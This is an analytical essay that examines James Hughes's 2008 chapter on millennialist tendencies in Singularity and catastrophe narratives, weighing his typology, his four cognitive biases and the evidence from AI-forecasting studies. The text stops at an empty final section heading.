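# James Hughes on Singularity narratives as secular millennialism

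## The chapter and the kinds of millennialism it distinguishes

"Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats" is a 2008 essay by the American sociologist James J. Hughes. It discusses a pattern well known to historians of religion, in which people expect the present world to end in upheaval and a perfect one to follow. Hughes argues that the same pattern shapes what secular people hope and fear from technology, including the Singularity, a predicted point at which greater-than-human machine intelligence changes the world in ways no one can foresee. He thinks the pattern distorts judgement but does not prove the hopes and fears false. On page 81 he separates the fear of nuclear war, "grounded in all-too-real possibility", from the fear of a prophesied supernatural end, and he takes no position on whether technological change really is accelerating.

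Hughes earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago and was teaching health policy at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, when the essay appeared. He also ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he had founded with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and its affiliate, the World Transhumanist Association. Transhumanists want to use technology to lengthen life and extend human abilities, and sceptics sometimes dismiss these aims as millennial hysteria. Hughes shares the aims, so he has no obvious motive to use the comparison with religion as an insult. But he has a position inside the movement to defend, and he applies the millennialist label more to his rivals than to his own group. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) described his association as "less millennialist" than the libertarian transhumanists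 who came before it, and called believers in the Singularity a "millennialist spinoff sect".

Oxford University Press published the essay as chapter 4, pages 73 to 90, of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. It appears in the book's background section, before the chapters on specific dangers such as asteroids and pandemics. In their summary on page 9, the editors say that end-of-the-world ideas meet real social needs and mobilise action, but warn that they "easily become dysfunctional and contribute to social disengagement". The next chapter, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also deals with errors of judgement about catastrophe. Yudkowsky reports laboratory experiments in which subjects misjudge probabilities. Hughes also refers to "cognitive biases", but his evidence is historical. He describes movements and points out similarities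 between them.

The essay was circulating before the book came out. Cannon (2008) quoted its abstract on a blog in April, in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*. In July the editors launched the volume at a conference in Oxford, where Hughes gave a half-hour talk on the same theme, *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases* (2008). In *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008), Hughes introduced Bostrom as one of his institute's own people and Ćirković as its new fellow. According to the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), another speaker, Steve Rayner, compared medieval millenarians, Melanesian cargo cults, far-left groups and environmentalists. Rayner asked which social conditions make predictions of catastrophe believable, while Hughes concentrated on the errors that come with believing them.

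### From handguns to extinction

The chapter opens with a theory about much smaller dangers. In *Choosing Preferences by Constructing Institutions* (1987), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people's preferences, including their sense of what is dangerous, come from the way they live with others. He sorted ways of life along two dimensions taken from the anthropologist Mary Douglas. "Group" measures how far membership of a group absorbs a person's life, and "grid" measures how much rank and role divide people from one another. People who know almost nothing about a proposed policy can usually still form an opinion by guessing whether it would strengthen or weaken social distinctions, or by seeing which side people like themselves have taken.

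Hughes cites a test of this idea by Gastil, Braman and colleagues (2005). *The "Wildavsky Heuristic" and the Cultural Orientation of Mass Political Opinion* surveyed 1,843 Americans and found that cultural orientation accounted for attitudes to gun control, the environment, capital punishment and gay marriage, even among people with little political knowledge and after controls for demographics, party and left-right ideology. The wider literature is substantial, and on environmental risks alone, the meta-analysis *Cultural worldviews and environmental risk perceptions* (2014) pooled 67 effect sizes from 15,660 respondents. Critics of the theory say worldviews explain only a modest part of the differences in how people perceive risk.

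Hughes observes that most of this research concerns fairly mundane hazards, such as handguns, nuclear power, genetically modified food and radiation from mobile phones. He claims that "a different and deeper set of cognitive biases" takes over when people contemplate the end of the species, but he offers no survey or experiment to support this. Wildavsky argued that people in the same country disagree about a danger because they live differently. Hughes instead describes an impulse that he calls pancultural, present from Europe to India to China over several thousand years. An impulse found everywhere cannot by itself explain why one person dreads a new technology and another longs for it. Hughes needs the varieties of millennialism to explain that difference, and he spends most of the first half of the chapter setting them out.

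### What people can do about the end

Eschatology is doctrine about how history or the world ends and what follows. Millennialism is one family of such doctrines. Hughes defines it as the expectation that the present world will perish and a perfect one will replace it, with a redeemer to cast down the evil and raise up the righteous. The name comes from the Book of Revelation, in which Christ reigns for a thousand years with the resurrected martyrs before the final judgement. Christians have long disagreed about how that reign relates to the rest of history. Hughes borrows three positions from this debate and sorts them by the role humans play in bringing about the perfect age.

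Human action plays almost no role in premillennialism. Everything must get terrible before it gets better, and nobody can alter the timing or the outcome; believers can only save as many souls as possible beforehand. Hughes's examples include the Millerites, followers of the nineteenth-century American lay scholar William Miller, who matched contemporary events to a timetable he found in Revelation. His predictions failed, but the movement helped to inspire churches that still flourish, among them the Seventh-day Adventists. Hughes finds a similar outlook in the Buddhist idea of *mappo*, an age so degenerate that people can barely reach enlightenment by their own efforts and must hope for divine help. The secular counterpart is a fatalist reading of Marx, in which the impersonal workings of capitalism will impoverish everyone, dissolve the old identities and institutions, and unite the world's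 workers in revolution. On this reading, revolutionaries only have to explain to the workers what is happening to them.

Amillennialists believe that the perfect age has already begun in some institution or movement, despite the evils that remain. After Augustine this became the official teaching of the Church. It held that the Millennium was the slow growth of the Kingdom of Heaven in believers' hearts under the Church's rule, and the authorities forbade attempts to calculate when the end would come. The Oneida Community in upstate New York (1848–1881) drew far more radical conclusions from the same premise. Its founder, John Humphrey Noyes, taught that the Second Coming had taken place in the year 70, so believers should live as citizens of the Kingdom at once, without monogamy or private property. Hughes's secular example is the orthodox communists and Maoists outside the Soviet Union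 and China, who took Stalin's and Mao's regimes for paradises that all humanity would eventually share.

Postmillennialists believe the perfect age will come only after specific human achievements. Hughes's examples include the Social Gospel, the Protestant current he connects with the campaigns against slavery and alcohol, and the theocratic movements of the far Christian right, which want Christians to govern. Another example comes from the scriptures about Maitreya, the next Buddha. (Hughes was briefly a Buddhist monk in Sri Lanka in the 1980s, which may explain how much the chapter discusses Buddhism.) In these texts, an apocalyptic war so disgusts humanity that it builds a flourishing civilisation, with wish-granting trees in the public squares and an average age at marriage of 500. A righteous king then dissolves the government and gives the state's property to Maitreya. Lenin's version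 of Marxism has the same structure. The course of history broadly favours the workers, but they may wander for centuries unless a revolutionary vanguard leads them.

Marxism appears under all three headings because they classify people by what they believe their own action can accomplish, and followers of a single doctrine can differ on that. This is the most useful feature of the scheme, but it also leaves much to the classifier's judgment, since a Marxist text will rarely show whether its readers are waiting for the revolution, admiring it abroad or making it.

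### Leaders, violence and the last page of the story

Hughes also distinguishes between messianism and millenarianism in movements that centre on human agency, whether magical or revolutionary. Messianism, in his usage, focuses on a particular leader or movement with a unique historical role. Millenarianism is the belief that revolutionary violence against the old order will help to bring in the new one, as many rebels believed in the European peasant revolts of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The two often occur together, as when rebels in China repeatedly followed men who claimed to be Maitreya. Hughes also mentions national messiahs such as George Washington, who in legend could never tell a lie, and Mao, cast as a modern Moses on the Long March. He never says exactly how messianism fits with the three positions on human agency, and the fit is loose because his basic definition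 of millennialism already includes a redeemer.

The remaining distinction is between utopianism and apocalypticism. Utopianism is the belief that historical trends lead inevitably to a wonderful outcome, and Hughes counts the Enlightenment's faith in progress as utopian. A belief is apocalyptic when the bad event it anticipates is cataclysmic or ends history altogether. Believing that something very bad may happen is not enough, because most millennialists see bad events as a prelude to good ones.

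Hughes finds few religious movements that are apocalyptic in this sense. Even in the Norse myth of Ragnarok, where gods and humans are defeated and the earth and heavens perish, a new earth and sun appear afterwards and the few survivors live in peace. He argues that a promise of something better, at least for the righteous, motivates people far more than a guaranteed bad end. Such promises have led people to take great risks together, from the medieval peasant revolts to the American civil rights movement. Belief in a final catastrophe with nothing after it became popular only in more secular times. Since the nuclear age began, the catastrophes people fear have grown to include environmental destruction, plague and asteroid strikes.

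The history is plausible, but it stretches the definitions. If millennialism is the belief that a perfect world will replace this one, then someone who expects nuclear war to end humanity, with nothing to follow, is not a millennialist. Hughes includes that person anyway, as the pessimistic case of the same impulse. He even says that long-term apocalypticism is "in a sense" the dominant scientific worldview, because most scientists see no way for intelligent life to outlast the heat death of the universe. But physicists reached that conclusion by calculation, and calling it apocalyptic describes the conclusion without showing any bias in their reasoning.

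### A private vocabulary and a very large category

Hughes uses familiar terms from religious studies in unfamiliar senses. In theology, the prefixes "pre" and "post" mark when Christ returns. In the standard account, given in the encyclopedia entry *Millenarianism*, premillennialists expect him before the perfect age and postmillennialists expect him after the elect have established it. Postmillennialism therefore implies a role for human agency, since somebody has to establish the age before Christ comes. Hughes makes human agency the basis of his definitions, which lets him apply the terms to Buddhists and Leninists. CenSAMM, a research centre on such movements, reserves the pre- and post- terms for Christian beliefs in its reference article *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021). The article also treats "millenarianism" and "millennialism" as near-synonyms,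 whereas Hughes keeps "millenarianism" for believers in revolutionary violence.

For comparison across cultures, CenSAMM recommends the religion scholar Catherine Wessinger's terms instead. Catastrophic millennialists expect the present order to collapse before salvation comes, while progressive millennialists expect to reach salvation by improving the world, usually with divine guidance. Wessinger also has a category that Hughes lacks, avertive apocalypticism, in which people can still prevent the catastrophe if they respond properly. The entry *New Religious Movements* gives the example of Elizabeth Clare Prophet of the Church Universal and Triumphant, who taught around 1990 that believers could prevent nuclear war by reciting spoken "decrees". Hughes's typology includes postmillennialists, who work to bring about something good, and apocalyptics, who expect something terrible, but it has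 no obvious place for people who sound an alarm because they think the disaster is avoidable. This omission matters in a chapter about catastrophic risk because those people are the most likely to write about such risks.

A larger worry is how much Hughes's definition of "millennialism" covers. The historian Norman Cohn, whom Hughes cites for his definition, required salvation to be collective, earthly, imminent, total and miraculous. Later scholars relaxed some of these conditions. *New Religious Movements* allows a heavenly salvation and replaces miracles with "superhuman agencies", to include groups that await rescue by extraterrestrials. Hughes's wording requires neither imminence nor anything superhuman, so he can include Marxism and fascism. Cohn himself had discussed how communism and Nazism resembled medieval millennial movements. But Hughes also includes the Augustinian Church, which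 taught that the Millennium would involve no abrupt break with the present world and condemned those who disagreed as heretics.

It is unclear how much a category this wide can explain. In *Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements*, the sociologist John R. Hall (2022) remarks on the "strikingly broad range" of groups that scholars bring under these terms, from peaceful preachers to holy warriors. Hughes's list runs from temperance campaigners to Al Qaeda, so knowing that a belief is millennial predicts neither violence nor failure. Hughes also doesn't settle why these movements resemble one another. He later endorsed the old thesis that Enlightenment ideas of progress are Christian eschatology in secular form. Such descent could account for Marx, but hardly for Buddhist hopes of Maitreya. A common human impulse could account for both, but Hughes infers the impulse from the resemblances it is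 supposed to explain. A wide label is also easy to abuse. CenSAMM notes that liberal writers have used millenarian language to discredit competitors on the left and right as fanatics.

The subdivisions are more useful than the broad category of millennialism, within limits. Violent movements, for instance, appear in more than one subdivision. *New Religious Movements* cites scholars who class the Nazis, the Khmer Rouge and Mao's movement as progressive millennialists, so convinced of progress that they would kill to speed it up. Such revolutionaries have more in common with violent catastrophists than with peaceful believers in progress, above all a rigid division of the world into good and evil. Believers' views on whether humans can help bring about the millennium are a better guide to their conduct. A believer who thinks the Kingdom waits on a reformed society has a millennial reason to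 campaign against alcohol, while one who thinks the date is fixed does not. But there is a counterexample even to this in the chapter. Hughes calls premillennialists "generally fatalists", yet one of those he names, the television preacher Pat Robertson, ran for President of the United States.

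## How Hughes applies the types to the Singularity and to technological catastrophe

Hughes turns to technology on page 79 of *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*. He takes his two main cases from the journalist Joel Garreau's book *Radical Evolution*, which describes a Heaven scenario and a Hell scenario for accelerating change. Heaven is the future the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts, and Hell is the one the computer scientist Bill Joy fears. Both men expect nearly the same inventions at about the same time.

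### The Techno-rapture

Kurzweil extrapolates from trends such as Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every 18 months. He finds similar curves in genetics, miniaturisation and telecommunications, and projects them to a Singularity in 2045. He expects people to put trillions of tiny robots into their brains and eventually to upload their minds into machines.

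Some people call the Singularity the "Techno-rapture", after the Rapture, in which God rescues the righteous from a world in torment. In this view, those who take up life extension early enough will survive until they can upload, while everyone else may be left behind. The roboticist Hans Moravec expects humanity's robot descendants to spread through space, where the strong will eat any being that cannot keep up. He thinks humans who linger on Earth may be eaten too. Hughes interprets this as the Tribulations for late adopters and the Millennium for an elect.

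The two stories divide humanity in the same way but for different reasons, since Christ judges the wicked while Moravec's humans perish because they are slow. Moravec's future is also not the perfect world that Hughes's definition of millennialism requires, because its inhabitants still devour one another.

The futurist John Smart offers a gentler version, in which telecommunications join all humans and machines into a "Global Brain". Smart compares this with the theology of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who thought a web of linked minds would culminate in union with God at an "Omega Point". Kurzweil jokes about the resemblance to religion, and one of his books includes a picture of him as a street prophet with a placard. But most Singularitarians, as believers in the Singularity call themselves, angrily reject the comparison and say they are only extrapolating from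 evidence.

### What Vinge wrote

Hughes traces the Singularity to a 1993 paper by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which he says forecast self-willed artificial intelligence by 2023. In that paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, but also that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Hughes adds that Vinge took the word "singularity" from the physics of black holes, but the paper does not make that comparison, and it credits the mathematician John von Neumann with an earlier use of the word. Vinge's notes for a later lecture, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, trace his own advocacy of the idea to a 1983 magazine column.

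These slips are small, but Hughes makes another that affects the argument when he says that exponential progress is a more fundamental idea than superhuman intelligence. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity, and without it technology would produce only a glut of riches. He listed four ways it could arise: in computers, in networks, through very close links between people and computers, and through biological improvement of the brain. He used the hardware trend to set his date, so attacking the trend weakens the date but doesn't refute the idea.

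Vinge also fits the millennial pattern less well than Kurzweil does. He thought human extinction and immortality were both possible, and he suspected that even the happiest outcome would be too strange for present notions of good and evil. Unlike a believer in the Millennium, he thought nobody could know what the perfect world would be like. He even described what people would see if he were wrong: hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever wake up.

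### Does technology advance by itself?

Hughes's central charge is that most Singularitarians depict innovation as "autonomous of human agency" (p. 80), just as most millennialists depict sacred history. These Singularitarians think wars, bans, energy crises or incompetence are unlikely to stop innovation. Kurzweil argues that the trends he cites have continued through wars, plagues and depressions. Hughes responds by citing writers on technology, including Jaron Lanier, who point to trends that stalled because the engineering proved too hard or people were slow to adopt the results.

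This answer misses part of Kurzweil's position. Fisher and Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable* that he accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off. He holds that a new technology then takes over, so the total keeps rising exponentially. A stall in one technology therefore doesn't contradict his view unless the total stalls too. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that the total is also an S-curve and that humanity is somewhere near its middle. An exponential and the early part of an S-curve look alike, so it is hard to tell from past data which of them is right. Modis's method has also failed at least once. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent.

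But a steady trend doesn't show that human choices are irrelevant to it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, suggest asking whether a given trend would have survived if history had gone differently. They judged that Moore's Law depended mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes, so a trend that outlasts a depression can still depend on institutions that people could change.

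The charge does hold against Kurzweil, because he claims much more than a robust trend. According to Fisher and Severini, he extends his law back to the Big Bang, finds in it the purpose of technological change, and calls the Singularity humanity's "destiny". They distinguish "strong transformationalists", who think such a transformation is certain, from "weak" ones such as Bostrom, who think it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Hughes doesn't make this distinction when he writes of "most Singularitarians".

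Vinge is a harder case. He wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government fears it, but he attributed this to human rivalry. Automation brings such military and economic advantages, he argued, that a country which bans it lets another get there first. He also wrote that "we are the initiators", and compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which small events can set off and perhaps direct. On this view people drive technology forward, though no one person or country can stop it. A critic would have to answer Vinge by showing how rivals could agree to hold back, rather than by citing inventions that stalled. Fisher and Severini point out that belief in inevitability makes such agreement harder, because it gives each competitor a reason to race.

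### Believers who want to steer

One group of Singularitarians defined itself by deliberate action. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, led by Yudkowsky, wanted to build a "friendly" superintelligence that would protect humanity from dangerous ones. In his 2012 article, Hughes quotes a list from Wikipedia, presumably added by a Singularitarian, of replies to the comparison with religion. The replies include the claims that humans cause the Singularity and that its nature is "contingent on human action".

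People who believe this are not fatalists. In Hughes's scheme, they would be postmillennialists, or messianists if they think only one group can succeed. Hughes wrote in 2012 that his 2008 chapter had analysed Yudkowsky and the institute as the "messianic" version of the movement, although the printed chapter names neither of them.

The label doesn't fully describe someone who thinks that superintelligence is bound to arrive but that its effects depend on what people do first. The 2012 article describes believers who combine these views. They think governments are too slow to matter, but a few programmers might decide between catastrophe and Millennium. Hughes sorts believers by what they think human action can accomplish, as if each had a single answer, but these believers have one answer about whether superintelligence will arrive and another about what it will do.

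Similar claims of inevitability have since appeared in US Senate hearings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI development to a gold rush. Leach takes this as evidence that a belief in technological inevitability ruled out slowing down. But people in a gold rush are chasing money, and Blumenthal may have been judging the political odds. That reading fits Vinge's argument about rivalry and doesn't require Kurzweil's belief in destiny.

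Leach also notes that the industry treated AI as unstoppable while warning that regulation could stall it. These claims can hardly both be true, but each is useful to a company that wants light regulation. Talk of inevitability may therefore come from self-interest as well as from something like faith.

Other recent critics find the same theme elsewhere. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two essays, one of them by Sam Altman of OpenAI, that present human-level AI as the next in a long series of ages, a view of history close to Kurzweil's. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) extends the criticism to people who warn of human extinction, but also reports that they want centralised control of AI. They would have no reason to ask for it if they thought the path was fixed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is more careful. It accepts that close attention to technical limits helps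 forecasters chart likely paths, but warns that they may overlook the moments when individuals and organised groups could change direction.

### Germs, nanotechnology and the year 2000

The pessimistic case begins with Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. He feared genetics, robotics and nanotechnology because their products, such as an engineered germ, could copy themselves, which guns cannot do. He called for a worldwide, voluntary "relinquishment" of these technologies. Hughes calls him an apostate from techno-millennialism and places him beside environmentalists and religious conservatives in a growing "Luddite apocalypticism".

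Hughes applies the label more broadly than his own definition of apocalypticism allows. One of his examples is the ETC Group, a lobby group that wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology because the technology could cause a catastrophe. Hughes at first admitted that Joy was reluctant to endorse legal bans, but by 2012 he left this out and wrote that Joy wanted the research "banned worldwide".

In 2005 Joy and Kurzweil jointly condemned the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they thought terrorists could use as a recipe. They wanted scientific organisations to agree on limits on publishing such information, and a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against engineered viruses. Hughes thinks the statement shows how much the prophets of Heaven and Hell have in common. He adds that within a year American government scientists had used the genome to develop a vaccine.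 The press release he cites describes an experimental vaccine that protected mice. This is a benefit of publication, but it doesn't show that Joy and Kurzweil had exaggerated the danger, and a vaccine was the kind of defence they had asked for.

Hughes thinks fear of bioterrorism misdirected public money. The Clinton administration began large preparedness programmes in the 1990s, although public health advocates such as Laurie Garrett wanted the money spent on natural epidemics. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration focused even more on bioterrorism, which Hughes considers both less likely and less deadly than pandemic flu. He attributes this focus partly to the millennial expectations of the religious right and the neoconservatives, and partly to lobbying.

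The comparison of the two risks is reasonable, but the explanation is weak. Hughes gives no budget figures or evidence of what officials believed, and he does not mention the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five Americans and gave the government an ordinary reason to spend. He also suggests, conversely, that there may have been too little apocalyptic anxiety about new plagues to make governments act, which the COVID-19 pandemic later made somewhat more plausible.

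Hughes uses the Y2K bug as an example of fear put to good use. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s had stored years as two digits, so computers might take 2000 for 1900, and writers in the late 1990s warned that power plants and air traffic control could fail. Some Christians saw the bug as a sign of the End Times, while secular survivalists bought generators and guns. Hundreds of thousands of engineers learned old programming languages to repair the code, and the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars. The date passed without major disruption, and many analysts credited the repairs, though Hughes concedes that people still dispute how much of the work was necessary.

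Even if the Y2K repairs did prevent a disaster, it is unclear how much millennial anxiety contributed. The engineers were fixing a known fault before a deadline, and the survivalists who expected society to collapse did none of the repairs. Hughes says only that anxiety drove the effort "in part", and he has no way to measure how much. Still, Y2K is a clear example of the preventive alarm that his typology leaves out.

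Hughes gives very little space to machines that destroy or replace humanity. They appear in Moravec's forecast, in a remark that Kurzweil acknowledges the possibility, and in the robotics on Joy's list. The pages on catastrophe are about germs, nanotechnology and old software. The now common reading of AI doom as a millennial belief is therefore largely other people's extension of his chapter.

### Do forecasters expect to be saved?

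Hughes reports that most predictions of "electronic transcendence" fall within the predictor's own expected lifespan, a claim that can be tested numerically. He adds that the technology writer Kevin Kelly suspected a bias towards optimism. Kelly had written about this in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on the blog The Technium. The post begins with Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who in 1993 compared the dates when people expected to upload their minds with the dates when they would turn seventy. According to a colleague, the two dates matched for every person. Maes kept no data, so Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity himself.

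Kelly's result was weaker than Hughes's summary suggests. Only half of the predictors expected the Singularity before they died, and Kelly assumed that they would live to 100. This assumption affects the count, since Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045. Kelly also thought people place their predictions before their own death mainly because they find it hard to imagine the world after it, not because they wish for immortality.

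Armstrong and Sotala tested the stricter idea that people predict AI will arrive at about the time they expect to die. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each of these to a single year. For 55 predictions, they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy and compare the expected year of death with the predicted arrival of AI. The two dates were within five years of each other in only 12 of the 55 cases, or 22 per cent. Some would be that close by chance, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the data did not support the law.

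The predictions did show a different pattern, with 34 of the 95 putting AI 16 to 25 years away. This suggests a more mundane explanation for Kelly's finding. A 40-year-old forecaster who predicts AI in 20 years will nearly always name a date within his lifetime, whether or not he hopes to live for ever.

Both authors worked at institutes close to the Singularity movement, and researchers from the Singularity Institute had built the database, so they had some interest in clearing forecasters of wishful thinking. But they made the data public, which allowed others to check their work. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column when they reported that experts and non-experts make similar predictions. That error doesn't affect the lifespan test. The research group AI Impacts ran a separate check in *The Maes-Garreau Law*, using a later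 version of the database. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, older predictors should expect it much sooner than younger ones, but the correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, practically zero.

Neither result fully rules out the suspicion. AI Impacts notes that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, whereas uploading might, so the pattern could still hold for predictions of uploading. The original database also covers only guesses made up to 2012. When forecasters expect the change within a few years, as in the scenario *AI 2027*, almost every date falls within the forecaster's lifetime, so comparing dates with lifetimes can no longer reveal a motive.

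### From Bacon to the Singularity

Hughes returned to the subject in 2012 in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, with a history that starts with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626). Bacon imagined an island whose scientists work to cure disease, prolong life and make new species. Hughes follows these hopes through Enlightenment thinkers such as Condorcet, who expected reason to end oppression and death, to the British Marxist scientists of the 1920s. J. B. S. Haldane expected people to choose their own genetic traits, and J. D. Bernal imagined space colonists with brains linked to machines.

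This longer history is evidence against treating fatalism as the norm in techno-millennial thought. Bacon's scientists work deliberately, with government support, and Haldane and Bernal hoped for a revolution. Hughes connects the belief in inevitability with the libertarianism common among American Singularitarians. If the Singularity will come anyway, nobody needs a government to bring it about. Hughes wanted public research, safety regulation and equal access to the results, so when he criticizes Singularitarians as fatalists, he is also arguing with political rivals.

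The article discusses machine catastrophe at greater length than the chapter did, and it ends with a warning about violence. Anarchists who cited the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, had recently named the Singularity Institute among their targets. But Hughes was puzzled that Singularitarians who feared an AI apocalypse had done so little themselves, beyond giving small sums to friendly AI research. He thought this was because they had not grown up with guns, had not served in the military and rarely lived near one another.

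## The four biases and whether they can be used as a test

Hughes wanted his history of millennialism to be of practical use. On page 84 of the 2008 chapter, he lists four "dysfunctional manifestations" that readers should look for in their own thinking. Two concern the outcome. Utopian optimism, which Hughes calls the manic error, is the tendency to expect a wonderful future, and apocalyptic pessimism, the depressive error, is the tendency to expect a terrible one. The other two concern human agency. Fatalist passivity is the belief that the outcome is inevitable whatever people do, and messianism is the conviction that particular individuals, groups or projects have a unique role in securing the Millennium.

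A person can have one bias from each pair. Kurzweil, as Hughes portrays him, is both utopian and fatalist. A programmer who thinks that only one small team can make superintelligence safe is messianic, and may be hopeful or desperate about the team's chances.

### The argument and its exceptions

The argument behind the list has three premises. The first is that thinking about catastrophe or utopia brings out millennial patterns in nearly everyone. Hughes writes on page 83 that "few will be immune", even among people who aspire to a calm, technical analysis. The second is that these patterns distort judgement of what is likely and what to do about it. The third is that people who know the history and look for its patterns in their own ideas can make what Hughes calls "some correction" for the distortion. He also thinks the patterns have some good effects, because millennial hopes comfort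 alienated people and can push slow institutions to act, as he believes they did over Y2K.

The conclusion is about people's judgement, and Hughes says on page 81 that he is not assessing the evidence for any forecast. He then allows an exception to each of the four biases. Fear during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was "entirely warranted", and optimism as the Cold War ended was at least understandable. Individuals such as Gandhi, Einstein and Hitler sometimes have a unique role in history. If colliding neutron stars sent a burst of gamma rays towards the Earth, people would be powerless.

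In each of these cases, a fact about the world, such as the missiles in Cuba or the energy of a gamma-ray burst, makes the reaction reasonable, though it may look just like a biased one. Hughes thinks people were right to be afraid during the missile crisis even though it ended without a war, so he must be judging them by the evidence they had at the time. That standard is sensible, but anyone who has examined the evidence already knows whether the fear is reasonable and learns nothing more from calling it "apocalyptic".

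### Labels for almost any strong view

At least one of the four labels fits almost anyone with a strong opinion about the future. A confident forecaster is utopian if the forecast is good and apocalyptic if it is bad. Someone who thinks nothing can be done is a fatalist, and someone who thinks one laboratory or one campaign will decide everything is a messianist. People avoid all four labels if they expect mixed results and think ordinary politics has a large influence over the outcome. This is roughly Hughes's own view, so the list favours moderate reformers before anyone has looked at the evidence.

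Moderate expectations can be mistaken too. In the next chapter of the book, Yudkowsky cites research on people on flood plains who treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. When dams and levees stop the smaller floods, people take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage goes up. Hughes touches on this problem when he suggests that governments have not been alarmed enough about new plagues, but he does not include complacency among his four errors.

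The best reply to these objections is that Hughes meant the labels as prompts for self-examination. He recommends "a form of historically informed cognitive therapy", in which people ask whether they are ignoring alternatives that would undermine their reaction. A cognitive therapist may ask a depressed patient what evidence supports a gloomy thought without implying that the thought is false. Similarly, someone convinced that AI will kill everyone could look for the best of the less bleak analyses and ask whether a law might change the outcome. Someone convinced that AI will abolish disease could do the same with the bleaker analyses, and either person might keep the same opinion but have better reasons for it.

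If the labels are only prompts, it does no harm that they fit so many views, since everyone with a strong view ought to check their own. But then showing that a label fits someone else's view is no argument against it. Hughes does not always observe this limit, as he uses the same vocabulary to criticise Singularitarians, Bill Joy and the Bush administration.

### Can people correct a bias by knowing about it?

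Psychologists can measure the errors in Yudkowsky's chapter, unlike those in Hughes's. In one experiment, based on a real lawsuit, Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. One group knew only what the city had known beforehand, and 76 per cent of them thought a flood was too unlikely to need precautions. A second group also learned that a flood had happened, and 57 per cent of them found the city negligent. The gap between the groups shows hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was predictable once it has occurred. Nobody can run the same comparison on beliefs about the Singularity, because nobody knows what an unbiased group would conclude.

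The experiment also casts doubt on Hughes's third premise. The researchers told a third group to avoid hindsight bias, and 56 per cent of them still found the city negligent. But Hughes asks his readers to search for particular alternatives they have neglected, which the experiment didn't test. Training has had more success than warnings. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which subjects gave ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the right answer. They should have been wrong 2 per cent of the time, but they were wrong 34 per cent of the time before training and 19 per cent afterwards. However, the training included a scored round of questions that showed subjects how badly they had done, and people who predict the end of the world don't get that kind of feedback.

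Knowledge of biases can even make people worse at reasoning. Taber and Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action, and found that the politically knowledgeable ones were more prone to bias, because they could raise more objections to unwelcome arguments. Yudkowsky worries that learning about biases gives people still more objections to raise. He warns that any true but uncomfortable idea "will seem to match the pattern of at least one psychological error". A critic can call a novel about an asteroid strike apocalyptic, he writes, but only astronomy and the historical record can give the yearly probability of a strike. He doesn't mention Hughes here, but he does criticise Garreau, who supplied Hughes's Heaven and Hell scenarios, for treating a slow rise in machine intelligence as a more mature idea than a fast one. Yudkowsky had a personal interest in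 this argument, since critics often explained his own forecasts psychologically, but that doesn't weaken his point about asteroids.

Yudkowsky thinks the experimentally studied biases are harder to abuse, because an accusation of bias can bring the discussion back to the facts. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. Anyone who accuses a forecaster of it will naturally list the details that make the forecast less likely, and others can check the list. Hughes's labels would be safer under a similar rule, if critics who called someone fatalist had to name the policy that person had overlooked.

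One of these experiments also comes close to Hughes's first pair. Finucane and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. When the information made the benefits seem larger, people judged the risks to be smaller, even though it had no bearing on the risks. They seemed to merge risks and benefits into a single good or bad feeling. Yudkowsky recalls that when he first thought about AI, he expected more benefit from it than from any other technology and felt no anxiety about it. He later concluded that the most powerful technologies also posed the most difficult risks. Hughes would probably have diagnosed the earlier attitude as utopian optimism, but the experiment explains it without reference to the Millennium.

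### Who or what ends the world

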